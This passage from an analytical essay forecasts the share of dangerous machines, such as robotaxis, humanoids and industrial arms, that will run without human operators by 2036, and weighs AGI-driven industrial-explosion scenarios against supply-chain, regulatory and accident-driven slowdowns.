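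The growth of electric and plug-in cars in China suggests the by-wire estimate is about right. These cars made up 49% of newly registered vehicles in 2025 but only 12% of those on the road, according to Gasgoo's *China has 469 million motor vehicles running on roads by 2025*. Steer-by-wire starts from under 1% of sales there, so even if its sales grew as fast as those of electric cars did, it would probably make up a similar share of the fleet by the end of the decade.

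### What the share is a share of

The middle forecast can produce almost any headline, depending on the denominator.

| What we count | Operator-free share in 2036, middle case |
|---|---|
| All vehicles and robots, including vacuum cleaners and small drones | 17% |
| Dangerous machines | 1.1% |
| Dangerous machines, weighted by hours in use | 12% |
| The same, without industrial arms | 4% |
| Road vehicles worldwide | 0.2% |
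| Road vehicles in one city with many robotaxis | 1.2% |
| The same city, weighted by hours on the road | 11% |

Robot vacuum cleaners account for almost all of the 17%. That figure is based on companies making twice as many wheeled robots a year as they do now and each robot lasting five years, which would put about 330 million in use.

The main forecast excludes robot lawnmowers, which barely qualify as dangerous. Epoch AI says their numbers are growing by over 300% a year. If 30 million were in use in 2036, including them would raise the operator-free share of dangerous machines from 1.1% to 2.8%, but they would add little risk of death. The forecast also excludes motorcycles. Including 600 million of them, without the lawnmowers, would lower the share from 1.1% to 0.8%.

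The share can be much higher in a city than worldwide. In its base case, BCG projects 350,000 robotaxis in the United States in 2035, or about 0.1% of the country's 300 million vehicles. If they were spread evenly over 30 cities with a million vehicles each, every city would have about 12,000, or 1.2% of its vehicles.

Robotaxis' share is even higher when measured by hours in use. Waymo's cars each cover about 230 km a day, which takes ten hours at an average of 23 km/h. If a private car drives for one hour a day, the 12,000 robotaxis account for 120,000 of the city's 1.1 million daily vehicle-hours. About one in nine vehicles passing a pedestrian would then have no driver. The share of vehicle-hours is a better measure of how often people meet the machines, and of how many an attacker could use at a given moment. No city is close to that share yet. In San Francisco and Beijing, robotaxis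 make up less than 1% of the taxi and ride-hailing fleet, according to Hagenmaier and colleagues.

The worldwide figure of 12% assumes that factory arms and warehouse robots run 16 hours a day and humanoids run eight. Most of those hours are spent behind fences, so the figure excluding industrial arms, 4%, is more relevant to the public.

Military drones make little difference to the share. If armies stored 11 million attack drones, equal to two years of Ukraine's present output, and a fifth of them could attack without a pilot, the middle estimate of the share would rise from 1.1% to 1.2%. If all of them could, it would rise to 1.7%. The effect on the number of people killed could be far larger.

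### How AI could break the trend upwards

All these forecasts assume that people will keep designing robots, building factories and running production lines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asks what would happen if AI could do that work. He uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what machines and buildings it owns, to calculate how fast an economy could copy itself if robots supplied all the labour.

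A simplified example shows why the number of machines could grow so fast. Suppose 100 machines make enough in a year to build another 100. People consume 80% of that output and 15% replaces worn-out machines, so the stock grows by 5%. Building more machines would be pointless because nobody would be free to run them. If robots can run them and people consume none of the output, the stock grows by 85% a year and doubles in just over a year.

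With the real tables, Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he includes construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. He assumes no new technology beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Cheap robots give employers a strong incentive to replace workers. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. At a tenth of a person's speed, it would still pay for itself in 14 months. The obstacle is competence, because a robot that needs a person standing next to it doesn't save that person's wages.

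Binder expects a slow start. Factories would first compete for the few available machine tools and construction workers, and electricity generation would take about four years to double. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year "within a few years".

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, robots then build robots without people, and factories later assemble products atom by atom. It discusses a case for doubling times of about a week. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in ten weeks, and the figures for 2036 above would no longer apply. But this would require manufacturing methods that nobody has demonstrated.

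Prices could fall quickly even without such methods. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) starts from a cost of about $100,000 per humanoid at 10,000 a year and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar power. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would then bring it down to about $10,000:

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which 80,000 Hours puts at 5% to 40% for other industries. At 5%, the same ten doublings leave the cost at $60,000. At 40%, it falls to about $600, less than the materials would cost. At 20%, reaching the middle scenario's price of $30,000 takes between five and six doublings, or roughly 420,000 robots a year, which is close to the scenario's 500,000 sales in 2030.

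### Car factories, gears and magnets

Supporters of fast growth often cite the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. Epoch AI compared yearly production growth before and after several surges in demand.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
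| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

In the most comparable cases, growth became 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. Wartime growth would be hard to match because governments had the power to redirect whole industries, but a robot that could do most manual work might attract even more money than a war.

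Ford needed eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars, according to Epoch AI. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West.

Judging by floor space, converting every car factory in the world would yield only about 79 million humanoid robots a year. Epoch AI estimates that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot a year and a car factory about 0.1 cars. A participant in the online discussion *How quickly could robots scale up* considers a claim of perhaps a billion humanoids a year within five years of conversion, which looks impossible on these figures. The claim looks possible if output is measured by weight, because a 1,800 kg car weighs as much as 30 humanoids of 60 kg, so the material in 87.7 million cars would make 2.6 billion robots.

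The two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 30. Floor space is probably the better guide for the next few years, because a humanoid has many small joints that somebody has to assemble and test, however little they weigh. But this method relies on a figure from Epoch AI that is based on one American factory's target, and that factory now makes no more than 500 robots a year.

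Parts set a lower limit at first. The following ceilings assume that humanoid makers buy the entire present world output of each part.

| Part | Humanoids a year it could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

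A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Robots with complicated hands could need three times as many. But making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms that making chips does, and Epoch AI expects output to at least quadruple by 2030.

Batteries are a much smaller problem. If each humanoid carried 2 kWh, 10 million of them would use 1% of the batteries the world makes in a year.

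Magnet supply is harder to judge, and Epoch AI gives no ceiling for it. Compact robot motors mostly use neodymium magnets, and the great majority of these come from China. At an assumed 3 kg per robot, 10 million humanoids would need 30,000 tonnes, probably more than a tenth of present world output. Mines and factories could supply that in time. But China restricted exports of some of these magnets in 2025, and a dispute could halt production at a robot maker outside China long before the world ran short of magnets.

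Epoch AI estimates how many humanoid robots companies could make if demand surged at the end of 2027, taking both factories and parts into account. It thinks that by the end of 2030 companies could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

### Why timing decides the matter

Suppose Binder is right, and "tens of millions" means 30 million robots in the fourth year after AGI arrives, with production doubling every year after that. If all of them are dangerous and need no operator, the share in 2036 depends almost entirely on when AGI arrives.

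| AGI arrives at the end of | Extra robots in use at the end of 2036 | Operator-free share of dangerous machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 930 million | 36% |
| 2030 | 210 million | 12% |
| 2032 | 30 million | 2.8% |
| 2034 | Almost none | 1.1% |

An industrial explosion that began in 2034 could transform the world by 2040 without changing the forecast for 2036. Sceptics therefore only have to show that it will be delayed by a few years, not that it is impossible.

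They also argue against the explosion itself. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that earlier transformative technologies didn't cause explosive growth, though he accepts some chance that AI will be different. Binder replies that no earlier technology could manufacture its own workers. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that AI will soon be able to do all the work.

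Tamay Besiroglu, who used to help run Epoch AI, criticises the related idea of an intelligence explosion. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he says this is like calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam engines multiplied physical power, but much else had to change before economies grew faster. For robots, those other changes would involve building codes, insurance, spare parts and trained repairers.

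Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder thinks this matters less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone who had done the other 19 could switch to it. That holds only if they can learn the task and live where it needs to be done. A shortage of people qualified to connect factories to the grid could delay a robot plant even while millions of former clerks looked for work.

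Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has given very little evidence of how likely it is. This is the fairest criticism, because Binder's tables accurately describe how steel and electricity flow between industries but can't show when a robot will be able to wire a house. Binder agrees that today's AI systems are far from AGI and says nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

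Companies' experience suggests that production of humanoid robots will be delayed. Elon Musk has said that almost every part of Tesla's Optimus humanoid is new and has no existing supply chain, according to the Bulgarian site Таралеж. Humanoid makers are also still looking for customers who need the robots' labour, whereas a car factory that switched to making tanks in wartime had a working design and an army waiting for it.

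### What could slow it down

Hagenmaier and colleagues warn that protests by taxi drivers could bring stricter rules for robotaxis. A serious accident can also end a company's service, as happened to Cruise. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis 14 months later. Waymo, however, kept operating in the city and grew.

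A fatal event across a whole fleet would probably bring a broader response. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight software acting on faulty sensor data had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American regulator kept the model grounded for 20 months, then let it fly again with changed software.

A two-year halt of this kind would cut the middle forecast for robotaxis from 1.5 million to about 0.6 million, because the fleet would lose two years of growth at over 60% a year. The overall share of dangerous machines that need no operator would stay close to 1.1%, since most of these machines are in factories. The city with 12,000 robotaxis would have fewer than half that number.

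A slump in China would affect the total more. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 20%, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Installations in the rest of the world stayed at about 250,000, so nearly all the growth came from China. If world installations stopped growing while more old robots wore out, the stock might reach only about 8 million by 2036, and the middle share would fall to just under 1%.

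Trade barriers would mostly change where the robots are. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, so an import ban could leave Western homes and factories with very few for several years. Binder doubts bans would last, because countries that allowed the robots would become much richer than those that didn't. That argument is stronger for robots that produce valuable goods than for robotaxis, which a city can ban without losing much of its income.

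### The assumption that matters most

Changing one part of the middle forecast at a time shows which uncertainties matter.

| Change to the middle case | Operator-free share in 2036 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Fast growth in industrial arms | 1.2% |
| Fast growth in robotaxis | 1.4% |
| Fast growth in humanoids | 1.9% |
| Fast growth in other driverless road vehicles | 2.2% |
| AGI-driven production after 2030 | 12% |

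The estimated share depends most on when AI becomes able to do ordinary physical work and build more robots. If that doesn't happen by about 2032, the largest remaining uncertainty is whether private cars will be able to drive themselves without supervision, because a software update could give millions of them that ability at once.

Like IHS, Waymo and Tesla, BCG expected driverless vehicles too soon. It once forecast that fully autonomous vehicles would make up 0.5% of production in 2025, according to Autocar Professional's *Autonomous vehicles to constitute almost 25% of global market by 2035*. That would have been about 440,000 vehicles in one year, but the world had only 6,500 robotaxis at the end of 2025, by Berg Insight's count. Goldman Sachs has also become more cautious about the near term. Its *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* implied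 a few million commercial driverless vehicles in 2030, though the bank admitted there that automation had come more slowly than it forecast in 2022. The bank now expects about 1 million in 2030, which is still more than 80 times today's fleet.
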